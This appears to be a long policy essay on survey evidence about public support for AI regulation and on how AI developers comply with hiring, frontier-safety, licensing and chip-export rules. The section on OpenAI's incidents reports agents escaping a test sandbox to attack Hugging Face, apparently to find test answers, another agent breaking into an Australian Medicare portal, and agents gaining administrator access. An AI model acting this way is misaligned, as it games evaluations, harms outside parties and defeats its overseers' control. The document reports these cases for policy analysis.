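Ordinary polls ask about one thing at a time, so a respondent can be in favour of safety, innovation, national control and international cooperation all at once. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, made people choose. In December 2025 they showed 14,239 adults in seven countries pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal had three features, set at random:

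- its purpose was either to protect people's safety from AI harms or to strengthen innovation
- either government authorities or technology firms would develop it
- it would apply either nationally or internationally

Each respondent judged nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Because the proposals' features were assigned at random, a feature that appears more often in the chosen proposals must have made people more likely to choose them.

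Safety mattered most to respondents, who were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal aimed at safety than one aimed at innovation. They preferred regulation by government to regulation by technology firms by only about 3 points, and international rules to national ones by about the same margin.

The table shows the results for each country alongside the Ipsos figures for trust in government. The last three columns are in percentage points, and brackets mark differences that could be due to chance.

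| Country | Trust government to regulate AI | Support for regulating AI (1 to 7) | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 31% | 5.40 | 16.8 | 2.8 | (0.4) |
| Britain | 39% | 5.54 | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| Brazil | 48% | 5.28 | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| Germany | 49% | 5.30 | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| South Africa | 55% | 5.07 | 14.2 | (−3.0) | 7.0 |
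| India | 65% | 4.77 | (3.0) | (1.6) | 5.4 |
| China | no figure | 5.59 | (1.3) | 10.5 | −4.0 |

The preference for government is weaker evidence than it looks. People saw the three topics in random order, and their preference for government was 4.0 points higher on the second topic they saw than on the first, and 2.9 points higher on the third than on the first. Since the average preference was only 2.9 points, the preference on the first topic must have been about half a point. People seem to have started with almost no view on who should write the rules and formed one while answering. The preference for safety did not change in this way.

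Support for AI regulation depends on how a question describes the alternative. In a 2026 survey by Ipsos and Google, also in Stanford HAI's report, 58% of people across the countries surveyed thought it more important to advance science, medicine and other fields through AI, while 41% put protecting affected industries through regulation first. More people chose innovation because the question linked it to benefits such as new medicine and linked regulation to protecting businesses.

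Trust in government made a difference to one of the choices, the one between government and technology firms. People who trusted government more had a stronger preference for it. People who trusted technology companies more had a weaker preference for government, but still leaned slightly towards it. Lundgren and Tallberg had not planned these comparisons and ask readers to treat them as exploratory. They also asked about trust after people had judged the proposals, so judging them may have influenced the answers.

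The three topics are quite different from rules on training powerful models or buying chips. In the workplace, where firms already run the technology, people had no clear preference between government and firms. They might feel the same about a technical licensing process they have never heard of.

### Does distrust create the demand?

Aghion and colleagues linked distrust to heavier regulation, and the AI polls seem to fit that pattern. Americans are among the least trusting people in the Ipsos survey, and most of them want more rules.

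In the six countries in the table with both figures, people with less trust tend to live where support for regulation is higher. The correlation is very strong (−0.90), but six countries are very few, and the two figures come from different surveys. India has the most trust and the least support of the six, but it is also the poorest, and people there may care more about growth. Including China could weaken or remove the correlation, because it has the highest support of all seven countries and its citizens usually tell pollsters that they trust their government.

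The pattern disappears among individuals. In Lundgren and Tallberg's data, the correlation between trust in government and support for regulating AI is 0.06, so trust accounts for less than half of one percent of the variation. People who trust government more tend to want slightly more regulation. The correlation for trust in technology companies is 0.04. Neither kind of trust had a clear effect once the researchers controlled for age, education, income, perceived risk and other differences.

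Distrust of government therefore doesn't stop people from wanting AI rules, but these surveys offer no good evidence that it makes them want more. This doesn't fully test the theory, because Aghion and colleagues mainly measured distrust of other people. It does count against a simple version in which people call for regulation because they think badly of officials or companies. Czeglédi's finding that low confidence in companies raises demand for regulation doesn't appear in these surveys either.

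### Fear of AI

Perhaps people want rules because AI frightens them. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 73% of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. In the seven-country data, after the same adjustments, people who saw AI as a risk scored 0.63 points higher on the seven-point scale of support for regulation than people who saw it as an opportunity. This was the largest difference for any attitude in the analysis.

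But fear can't fully explain support for regulation. People who saw AI as neither a risk nor an opportunity supported regulation slightly less than the optimists did. A high level of education raised support by 0.66 compared with a low one, about as much as seeing AI as a risk did. In Navigator Research's poll, frequent AI users were more often hopeful (40%) than anxious (26%), yet 62% wanted more regulation, as did 57% of people who said they loved the technology.

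Many people may expect a powerful technology to come with rules, as medicines and aircraft do, and fear adds to that expectation. If so, public demand for rules should continue even if AI becomes familiar and people stop worrying about it.

### Distrust of companies

It is doubtful that Americans turn to the government because they distrust companies even more. More Americans in the Pew survey lacked confidence in the government than in companies. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) also found that Americans trusted AI companies more than the federal government to use AI responsibly, although more people distrusted than trusted each of them. Using AI differs from regulating it, but the result does not support the idea that people see the government as the safer choice.

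The evidence elsewhere is mixed. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* reports that 54% of people across 30 countries trust their government to regulate AI, while 48% trust companies that use AI to keep their data safe. The questions are about different tasks, so the six-point gap is hard to interpret. Participants in the seven-country experiment generally trusted technology companies more than government, especially in India and South Africa.

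Someone can think a company more competent than the government and still not want it to write its own rules, because it would have a conflict of interest. When Navigator Research asked Americans to pick the three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI, 33% included a new federal agency and only 21% included AI companies.

### Distrust because there are too few rules

The polls are also consistent with the reverse explanation, that people distrust the government because it has not regulated AI. Stephanie Stewart, a teacher in Utah quoted by Fortune, complained that President Trump was going to let the companies do whatever they wanted. Someone who thinks that could tell a pollster that they want more regulation and have little confidence in the government to provide it, and the first answer would explain the second.

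A 2025 survey by the Civic Health and Institutions Project, an academic polling group, asked whether federal regulation of AI would go too far or not far enough. Stanford HAI reports that 41% of Americans expected it not to go far enough, 27% expected it to go too far, and most of the rest were unsure. In all 50 states, more people worried about too little regulation than about too much. People who answered "not far enough" both wanted rules and had a low opinion of the government.

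If government inaction on AI causes much of the distrust, a strict and well-run AI law could raise confidence in the government. If the distrust is older and more general, the public would be sceptical of the law from the start and might remain so. Surveys of the same people before and after a law takes effect could help distinguish between these explanations.

### Trust that follows the party in power

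One change in the Pew data has little to do with AI. The table shows the share of Americans with little or no confidence in each institution. It groups independents with the party they lean towards.

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Government to regulate AI** | | |
| Democrats | 54% | 74% |
| Republicans | 70% | 61% |
| All adults | 62% | 67% |
| **Companies to develop and use AI responsibly** | | |
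| Democrats | 59% | 65% |
| Republicans | 60% | 53% |
| All adults | 59% | 59% |

In 2024, under President Biden, Republicans were 16 points more likely than Democrats to doubt the government. By February 2026, a year into President Trump's second term, Democrats were 13 points more likely to doubt it. The national figure moved by only five points because the shifts in the two parties mostly offset each other. In the Pew Research Center figures for companies, the parties shifted in the same directions but by less, and the national figure did not change.

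Republicans had already become the more trusting party by March 2025, about two months after the change of president. In a Pew survey from that month, cited by The Next Web, 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI. The wording was different, so the exact numbers can't be compared with those in the table.

Democrats may have been reacting to policy, since Trump has opposed slowing AI development and Democrats are more likely to think it is moving too fast. Policy explains the Republican shift less well, because most Republicans also want more regulation, yet their confidence rose under a president who resists it. Party loyalty is the more natural explanation. Opinions of foreign regulators seem to work similarly. In Pew Research Center's *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?*, people were more likely to trust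 each of the three if they liked it in general.

When trust in government depends on which party holds power, rules have a legitimacy problem. Suppose Congress required people to label AI-made videos, and people felt more obliged to obey when they trusted the government. If an election then put the other party in power, the rule and the penalty would stay the same, but millions of people would become less willing to comply and millions of others more willing. Similarly, a developer that lost its licence from a federal agency could appeal to the half of the country that distrusted the current president, and could delay complying in the hope of a friendlier one.

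People are less likely to doubt the government's ability to regulate AI when their own party holds the White House, but most still do. In 2024, 54% of Democrats doubted it, and in 2026, 61% of Republicans did.

Compliance may be steadier than these answers suggest. During the pandemic, reported compliance was associated with trust in public health institutions, not in national leaders. If Americans think of the president when asked about "the government", their answers could swing with every election while their willingness to follow an agency's rules changed much less. That would require people to see the agency as separate from the president, which is harder if the president can dismiss its head at will.

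### The appeal of independent experts

In Navigator Research's poll, Americans most often trusted independent experts from outside both the government and the AI industry to regulate AI, with 48% including them among their three choices. The new federal agency was well behind. An international body, at 21%, did no better than the AI companies, and 17% of respondents trusted nobody on the list.

The preference makes sense if people doubt the government's competence and the companies' motives. It also fits Levi's argument that people have reason to trust officials who face limits on their power. A panel with fixed terms and published criteria would be less likely to lose half the public's trust at each election.

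The poll question, however, describes the experts as independent, and independence would be the hardest part to secure. Somebody would have to choose and pay them. If a president appointed them, the other party might soon stop seeing them as independent, and if companies paid them, nearly everyone might. Many people who know enough to test a frontier model have also worked for an AI developer or hope to. Experts outside the government also cannot fine a company or revoke its licence, so any system that uses them still needs an authority with legal power. The 48% is best read as support for having outsiders write the standards and check the models, which could make an agency's decisions easier to accept.

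### Support costs nothing

Supporting regulation in a survey doesn't commit people to anything. Participants in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment also rated every proposal from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). The estimates imply an average of 4.81 for the most popular design, international safety rules written by governments, and 4.46 for the least popular, national rules to promote innovation written by technology firms. People who rate opposite policies almost the same are mostly expressing goodwill towards the word "regulation". The designs separated only when participants had to choose between two, with the most popular winning about 59% of its comparisons and the least popular about 41%.

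Respondents in the experiment did not have to accept a slower chatbot, a higher price or foreign inspectors in return for the rules they chose. Their preference for international rules might shrink if the proposals mentioned ceding national control, as American support for cooperation on AI shrank in the survey covered by Axios.

Many people also answer these surveys with little knowledge of AI. Fewer than a quarter of the people in the experiment correctly answered three simple questions about AI, including one that asked them to identify an AI company. Such opinions can change quickly when a scandal or a campaign gives people something definite to think about.

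Lundgren and Tallberg argue that rules in line with public preferences are more likely to "command public trust, sustain compliance, and endure politically". The claim about endurance seems the safest, since legislators can see from polls what the public prefers. The claim about compliance comes from research on other subjects, and the experiment did not test it. Majority support for strict licensing also does not show how a developer's lawyers will respond to it.

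Surveys could provide better evidence about compliance if they included questions about it. Germans' answers about voluntary COVID vaccination predicted uptake well, probably because the question concerned a specific act they would soon have to decide on. Pollsters could similarly ask people whether they would leave the label on an AI-made picture if removing it took two seconds, or ask engineers whether they would report an unlicensed training run to a regulator headed by an appointee of the party they oppose. Few surveys of AI regulation include such questions, so for now the best evidence on compliance is what companies and users have done under existing rules.

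## Compliance records of AI developers and the case of model licensing

California has had a safety law for frontier developers since January 2026, and New York and Illinois will follow in January 2027. These laws cover companies, which don't respond to rules the way a taxpayer or parent would, so research on regulated businesses is a better guide to what they will do than most research on individuals.

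### Why companies comply

The deterrence account treats companies as "amoral calculators", but Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan (2005) noted that little research had measured whether large penalties make companies comply. The same researchers compared several countries, in work described in *Building Better Compliance*, and sorted the influences on companies' environmental behaviour into three groups, roughly regulation, the market and social pressure.

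*When Social Norms and Pressures Are Not Enough* (Thornton, Kagan and Gunningham, 2009) also counts managers' own commitment to obeying the law among the reasons firms comply. The paper is about trucking, where norms and public pressure fell short, as its title suggests. Frontier developers such as OpenAI are much better known than most trucking companies, so they have more reputation to lose.

Managers' opinion of the regulator also affects compliance. In 1982 Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan argued that inspectors who assume the worst and enforce every rule to the letter teach companies to do the minimum and contest the rest. Christine Parker later described a related problem in Australian competition law. When fines are too small to deter, the regulator has to convince managers that the offence is morally serious, and managers who think the law is illegitimate resent being told this. Frédérique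 Six and Koen Verhoest argue that trust and control can support each other in regulation.

When a company and its regulator do not trust each other, lawyers tend to take over the relationship. The company answers only what the regulator asks and looks for the creative compliance that McBarnet described. This is the most direct way distrust could affect AI developers, and it has little to do with whether the public trusts the government.

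### New York City's hiring law

The longest compliance record for any AI rule of this kind comes from New York City. Since July 2023, employers there that use certain automated hiring tools have had to pay for a yearly independent audit for race and gender bias, publish the results and tell applicants about the tool. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 students posing as job seekers checked 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices from 13 (about 3%).

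Nobody could say how many of the others had broken the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement, for instance because its score outweighs every other factor. Two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit, depending on how each described its hiring process. An employer without a published audit might have no such tool, might have decided its tool was not covered, or might have done the audit and hidden it. "Null compliance" refers to this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't.

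The published results were suspiciously good. Under an American rule of thumb, investigators look for discrimination when one group's selection rate is below 80% of the rate for the most successful group, and nearly all the published audits showed ratios above that threshold. The audited tools may have been fair, but an employer with a bad result also had good reason not to publish it, because doing so could invite a discrimination lawsuit costing far more than the hiring law's maximum penalty of $547,500 a year.

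Gerchick et al. (2025) found only 44 public reports, covering 116 audits, by November 2024. A year later the state comptroller judged New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). AI Audits USA, a website about these audits, reports that city staff found one problem among 32 companies, while the comptroller's team found at least 17 possible breaches among the same companies. If the city catches one breach in 17, the expected penalty for ignoring the law all year is at most about $32,000.

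Distrust isn't needed to explain this record. Employers decided for themselves whether the rule applied to them, and hardly anyone checked.

### Frameworks under SB 53

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers about five to eight companies. Each must publish a safety framework that sets out how it tests for catastrophic risks and what it will do if it finds them. The company writes its own framework but must then follow it, and faces penalties of up to $1 million per violation. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving the government ways to check them.

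METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) names twelve companies that had published safety policies before the law took effect. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a review of American and foreign proposals, found that modest bills resembling existing industry practice had become law while the strictest had failed. A high publication rate is therefore weak evidence of whether a company would obey a rule it disliked.

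Whether companies follow their frameworks is in dispute. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards at that level to keep a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused the company of skipping them. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.3-Codex could not, but conceded that it had no definitive test for that ability.

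Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous. Either reading could be sincere. But OpenAI was interpreting its own document and choosing the test that decided whether it applied, while the financiers in McBarnet's research had to search for gaps in a law written by others.

In September the Midas Project made a second set of accusations, which Forlini (2026) describes in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. In May OpenAI had published a new framework in which it promised to place every new model in a risk tier for each of four dangers, including loss of human control. It then released GPT-5.6 in preview and final versions, followed by GPT-6 Astra, without publishing a tier for any of them. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied and pointed to assessments under an older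 framework. According to the Midas Project, that older framework does not assess loss of control. These remain allegations, and outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI never assigned the tiers or only kept them private.

Companies can avoid breaking a promise by changing it first. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of developers' safety frameworks and found that 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened or removed them. The companies' announcements and change lists did not clearly identify 64% of the important changes, and they left out weakened commitments more often than strengthened ones (70% against 52%).

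The 64% depends on a strict standard, which counts a change as undisclosed even if the company mentioned the topic but not what had changed. Counting only changes that the company left out completely gives 30%. Zhu also relied on an AI system for the first round of coding, and no second person coded the documents independently. Some of the revisions predate SB 53, so they do not show how companies behave under it. Still, the law requires only that a company publish an important revision within 30 days and justify it. A company could do both, and give good general reasons, without saying that it had removed a test.

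SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but there is almost no public record of compliance with this requirement. A provision reproduced by Counsel Stack exempts the reports from California's public records law. The state will publish yearly summaries without names, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, told a hearing in August 2026 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Outsiders know which companies the California law covers, which they could not tell in New York City, but they cannot see most of what those companies submit.

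### Who signed the European code

The European Union offers developers a voluntary code of practice for showing that they comply with its AI Act. Signatories must keep a safety framework and, as Zhu notes, send each update to the EU's AI Office. By August 2025 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral had signed. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, objecting that other parts would harm innovation and that the copyright terms went too far.

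Meta openly refused to sign the code at all. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the act. The refusal had little legal effect, since the act binds Meta with or without a signature. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025) records a wider pattern, in which Meta lobbied against California's first safety bill, SB 1047, and opposed New York's through industry groups.

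Meta's refusal to sign the code makes it look like a resister in Valerie Braithwaite's terms, but a resister may still comply once it has a binding duty to. Signing is an equally poor guide to behaviour, because a company might sign to earn the regulator's goodwill or because its rivals did. The list of signatories is therefore better evidence of companies' attitudes to the code than of their compliance with it.

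### What a $1 million fine can do

New York's RAISE Act will apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), they must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, and a first violation carries a fine of up to $1 million. In the deterrence calculation used earlier, a 50% chance of detection makes the expected fine $500,000 at most. If the fine were all it had to lose, a company would break the rule whenever doing so saved more than the expected fine.

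Frontier developers often have more than $1 million at stake. If a required safety test would delay a release and cost a developer $20 million in sales, a $1 million fine would not deter it from skipping the test, even if it were certain to be caught.

Now suppose exposure would also cost $39 million in lost customers and legal bills. At a 50% chance of exposure, the expected loss is half of $40 million, just enough to make the test worthwhile. Doubling the fine would add only $500,000 to the expected loss, while raising the chance of exposure from 50% to 60% would add $4 million. When a company's reputation is worth much more than the fine, legislators can probably achieve more by paying for inspectors than by increasing the penalty.

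Illinois has gone furthest in that direction. Its SB 315 will require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). How well the audits work will depend largely on who chooses the auditors and what they may look at.

Employees are the other likely source of exposure. SB 53 bans retaliation against staff who report serious dangers or violations, and requires large developers to let them raise concerns anonymously inside the company. Skadden explains that the burden of proof shifts to the employer once an employee alleges retaliation. But these protections cover only people whose job is to assess or manage AI risks. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments for narrowing them. An engineer who runs the data centre might be the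 first to notice a problem and still not be covered.

Many AI workers seem willing to speak up. The Next Web reports that in July 2026, 1,134 industry insiders signed a letter asking the federal government for a way to slow the race between companies. But signing a letter with a thousand others is much safer than reporting one's own employer.

Reputation can also work against a reporting rule, because an honest report of an accident may drive customers away. If a public report would cost a company $30 million and hiding the accident carries an expected loss of $20 million, the company does better to hide it. Reporting becomes the better choice if the report is confidential and costs $5 million in legal work and follow-up questions. That is a fair argument for keeping reports secret, as California does, but secrecy leaves the public relying on the state to notice when a company reports nothing.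 Publishing each report after some months might keep much of the benefit of secrecy.

### What the OpenAI incidents show about reporting

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with the usual safeguards switched off. Its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to find the answers to the test. Mission Local, a San Francisco news outlet, reports that about 700 agents took part.

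According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which began the state's lawsuit in November, OpenAI claims that it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it. If so, OpenAI could not have reported the attack promptly. A reporting deadline that starts when the company discovers an incident rewards poor monitoring, unless the law also requires the company to monitor its models.

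California's law did not require OpenAI to report the attack even after the company knew about it. A state emergency official told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the law covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI disclosed the attack voluntarily after Hugging Face had announced the break-in. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed similar escapes. Other developers may have had none, or may have had some they did not disclose.

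The Australian case shows how long a disclosure can take when no law sets a deadline. On 19 June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses government emails to reconstruct what happened next.

| Date (2026) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
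| 19 June | Agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach after reviewing billions of past runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a government address meant for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Government staff first notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the security flaw | 88 |
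| 19 September | Prime minister's office and national cyber officials learn of it | 92 |

OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records. *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long' for OpenAI* (Kobie, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese still thought the company had taken "way too long". OpenAI took 54 days to record the breach, mostly because of weak monitoring. The next 29 days of delay are harder to excuse because the company knew about the breach by then. If a 72-hour rule like New York's had applied, OpenAI would have had to report the breach by about 15 August.

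The government also lost time. An email about a breach of a national health service sat for more than a day in an inbox that staff checked once daily, and another eight days passed before it reached top officials. A reporting law would need an office that developers know to call, with staff who can tell a serious report from a minor one.

Developers also control much of what outsiders learn after an incident. OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the research group Redwood Research investigate the Hugging Face attack. But it limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards or response had worked. The California Attorney General accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with blog posts, public information and redacted messages. According to the complaint, OpenAI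 has admitted to the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to describe every case.

If that account is accurate, it shows the legalism that research on distrust would predict. Distrust may not be the cause, though, because almost any company facing a lawsuit would let its lawyers limit what it says. Other developers could also learn from the lawsuit to say less. The state might answer that OpenAI is in court for poor safeguards, not for admitting to them, but a cautious legal department may still consider such admissions risky.

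OpenAI has since asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing. The change would require reports when a model could get past an outside organisation's security and expose confidential information, according to The Next Web. That would probably cover the Hugging Face and Medicare cases. It seems to leave out attacks that stay inside the company, such as one in the complaint where agents gained administrator access to critical OpenAI systems. Such attacks may be the best early warnings, because the same behaviour could later reach someone else's computers.

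### Proposals to license models

Licensing would require a company to satisfy a regulator before releasing a model, whereas under SB 53 the state may ask after the release whether the company followed its framework.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals before Congress, none of which had become law by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the closest to licensing because companies would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

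A rule about release would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, since one of the models involved was unreleased. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers increasingly use powerful models internally to do AI research, with little outside oversight. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of any assessments they make of the risk from internal use, normally every three months, through a portal provided by Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Unlike a regulator that saw only finished models, evaluators inside the company could check whether these summaries were true.

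### Do licences protect the largest companies?

Critics of licensing fear regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. The cost of a licence alone can protect established companies. If an application costs $20 million, a developer with $20 billion in revenue pays 0.1% of it, while a start-up with $100 million pays 20%. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI asked for tougher rules in August. It was natural to suspect that the company wanted a "regulatory moat", a barrier that keeps competitors out.

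OpenAI's record makes the suspicion reasonable but does not prove it. The company opposed SB 1047 in 2024, supported SB 53 only after the governor had signed it, and later began asking for more regulation. The July attack could explain this change equally well. Meta's position also fits the theory poorly. As one of the largest developers, Meta should have welcomed licences if they reliably protected big companies, but it criticised SB 1047's safety requirements as too broad.

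So far, the evidence that companies weaken rules is stronger than the evidence that they use them against competitors. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) describes how SB 53 lost safety and liability provisions after industry lobbying. A revenue threshold of $500 million, as in New York, also spares most start-ups the cost of compliance, though it gives a growing company a reason to keep its revenue just below the threshold.

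Regulatory capture can happen without lobbying, because so few people understand the technology. Ziosi and colleagues wrote their advice on implementing SB 53 with help from several outside experts. By the time it appeared, one contributor had moved to the California office that receives incident reports, another had joined Anthropic, and an adviser had joined OpenAI. These moves don't suggest that anyone acted improperly. But a licensing agency would hire from the same small group, and its staff might hesitate to refuse a licence to a company they hoped to join.

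### Open-weight models from abroad

An American licensing requirement is hard to enforce against a company with no staff, customers or property in the United States. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, says that open models, many of them Chinese, are only months behind the best closed ones. If a regulator refused to license a model because it was too good at hacking, a foreign developer might publish the weights of a similar one by the end of the year. Americans could then download it, as users abroad once copied PGP.

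Refusing the licence would still gain some time. If foreign open models are six months behind, software companies have six months to fix the flaws that the unlicensed model could have exploited. The regulator could also require American cloud companies to get approval before offering a foreign model as a service, which would cover most businesses but not people who run the model themselves. But strict licensing might push customers towards unlicensed models with weaker safeguards. Licensing is therefore better for delaying a dangerous capability than for keeping it out permanently.

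Foreign competition also affects American companies' willingness to comply. A developer that waits three months for approval while a rival abroad releases freely may feel like the sucker in Levi's account. American rivals can have the same effect. A Google DeepMind employee who had called for a slowdown, quoted by The Next Web, doubted that xAI would ever slow down voluntarily. This partly supports licensing, because a rule that binds every domestic competitor removes their worry about each other.

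### How much compliance to expect

Frontier developers are few and well known, and one that released a model without permission could lose a huge market. The strict nursing-home mandates suggest that nearly all of them would apply for a licence and wait for a decision, including those that had campaigned against the law.

AI developers are few and famous, but that makes much less difference to what happens inside the company. A regulator can't see from outside whether a developer ran a test properly, tried to draw out the model's full abilities, or described an accident accurately. Even OpenAI missed what hundreds of its agents were doing. The disputes over its frameworks suggest that a developer accused of a breach will usually say it read the rule differently, which is hard to disprove when the developer wrote the rule. Developers would have less room for that defence if the regulator wrote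 the licensing conditions and included tests that outsiders could repeat.

A government that relies on a developer's models may also hesitate to suspend that developer's licence, and companies would notice. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, reports that OpenAI's models may have crossed a threshold at which the company's own policy required it to temporarily pause their development. OpenAI later paused part of its training for two weeks, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. A regulator would have to be willing to order such a pause against the company's wishes and keep it in place while competitors caught up.

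## Compliance records of controls on AI chips and computing power

Developers need thousands of advanced chips to build a frontier model, and most of the best ones come from one American company, Nvidia. A government that cannot see what a developer does can therefore try to limit the chips it can buy or rent. The United States has done this to Chinese companies since October 2022, so chip controls have a longer compliance record than California's safety law or New York City's hiring law.

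### The American controls

The Commerce Department tightened its chip controls in October 2023. Nvidia then sold China the H20, a weaker chip designed to fall outside the new controls. This was ordinary compliance if the controls aimed to keep only the fastest chips from China, and creative compliance if they aimed to hold back Chinese AI in general. Commerce required a licence for the H20 in April 2025 and lifted that restriction in July.

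The US Commerce Department's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) replaced a presumption that it would refuse licences to export some more advanced chips to China with case-by-case review. The law firm Baker McKenzie names Nvidia's H200 as one of the eligible chips. One condition, set out in the Federal Register, limits a product's shipments to China and Macau to half of what American users receive.

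The rule of 19 November 2026 extended the controls to rented computing. According to Morrison Foerster, the limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", counted across linked data centres so that operators cannot avoid it by dividing a customer's work among them. Nvidia's H100 chip, which researchers use as a common measure, scores just under 16,000, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

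A seller needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" that a data centre will serve such customers. That could reward sellers who ask few questions, although American export law treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge. Stan (2026) explains in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the Commerce Department may also punish countries that tolerate evasion, for instance with import restrictions. That would give Malaysia and Singapore a reason to enforce an American rule.

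Congress may soon tighten controls on chip exports. Leaders of both houses had agreed by early December to add three chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled support for the bills on 3 December.

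### How many chips reached China illegally

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) collected public allegations of smuggling up to the end of 2025. The chips involved have the combined computing power of about 282,000 H100s, and two cases account for almost nine tenths of that total. In one, the Justice Department accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware, though the indictment explicitly alleges only that $510 million worth reached China. In the other, journalists found that the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Courts have not yet tested most of these allegations, and the missing chips may not all be in China.

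Indictments and news reports cover only detected smuggling, so Epoch AI had to estimate the rest. It assumed that investigators and journalists detect between 10% and 80% of smuggling, with a median of 25%. This assumption is based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, and the result depends heavily on it. For example, if the chips known to have been smuggled into China were equivalent to 150,000 H100s, the total would be 600,000 at a 25% detection rate, 1.5 million at 10%, and under 190,000 at 80%.

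Epoch AI also estimated smuggling from the buyers' end, by multiplying the number of Chinese sellers journalists had found by the amount each seemed to sell. It then combined the two estimates. The table compares these results with earlier estimates by the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) and the newsletter ChinaTalk. All figures are in H100 equivalents, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| Period | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI's estimate |
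|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS: 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk: 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.29 million) |
| Both years | ChinaTalk: 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.59 million) |

These estimates agree, but they share inputs, so one mistake could affect all three. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI took assumptions from CNAS about how much each seller trades. Trade records are a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Differences in bookkeeping might explain part of the gap, but smuggling would also produce one.

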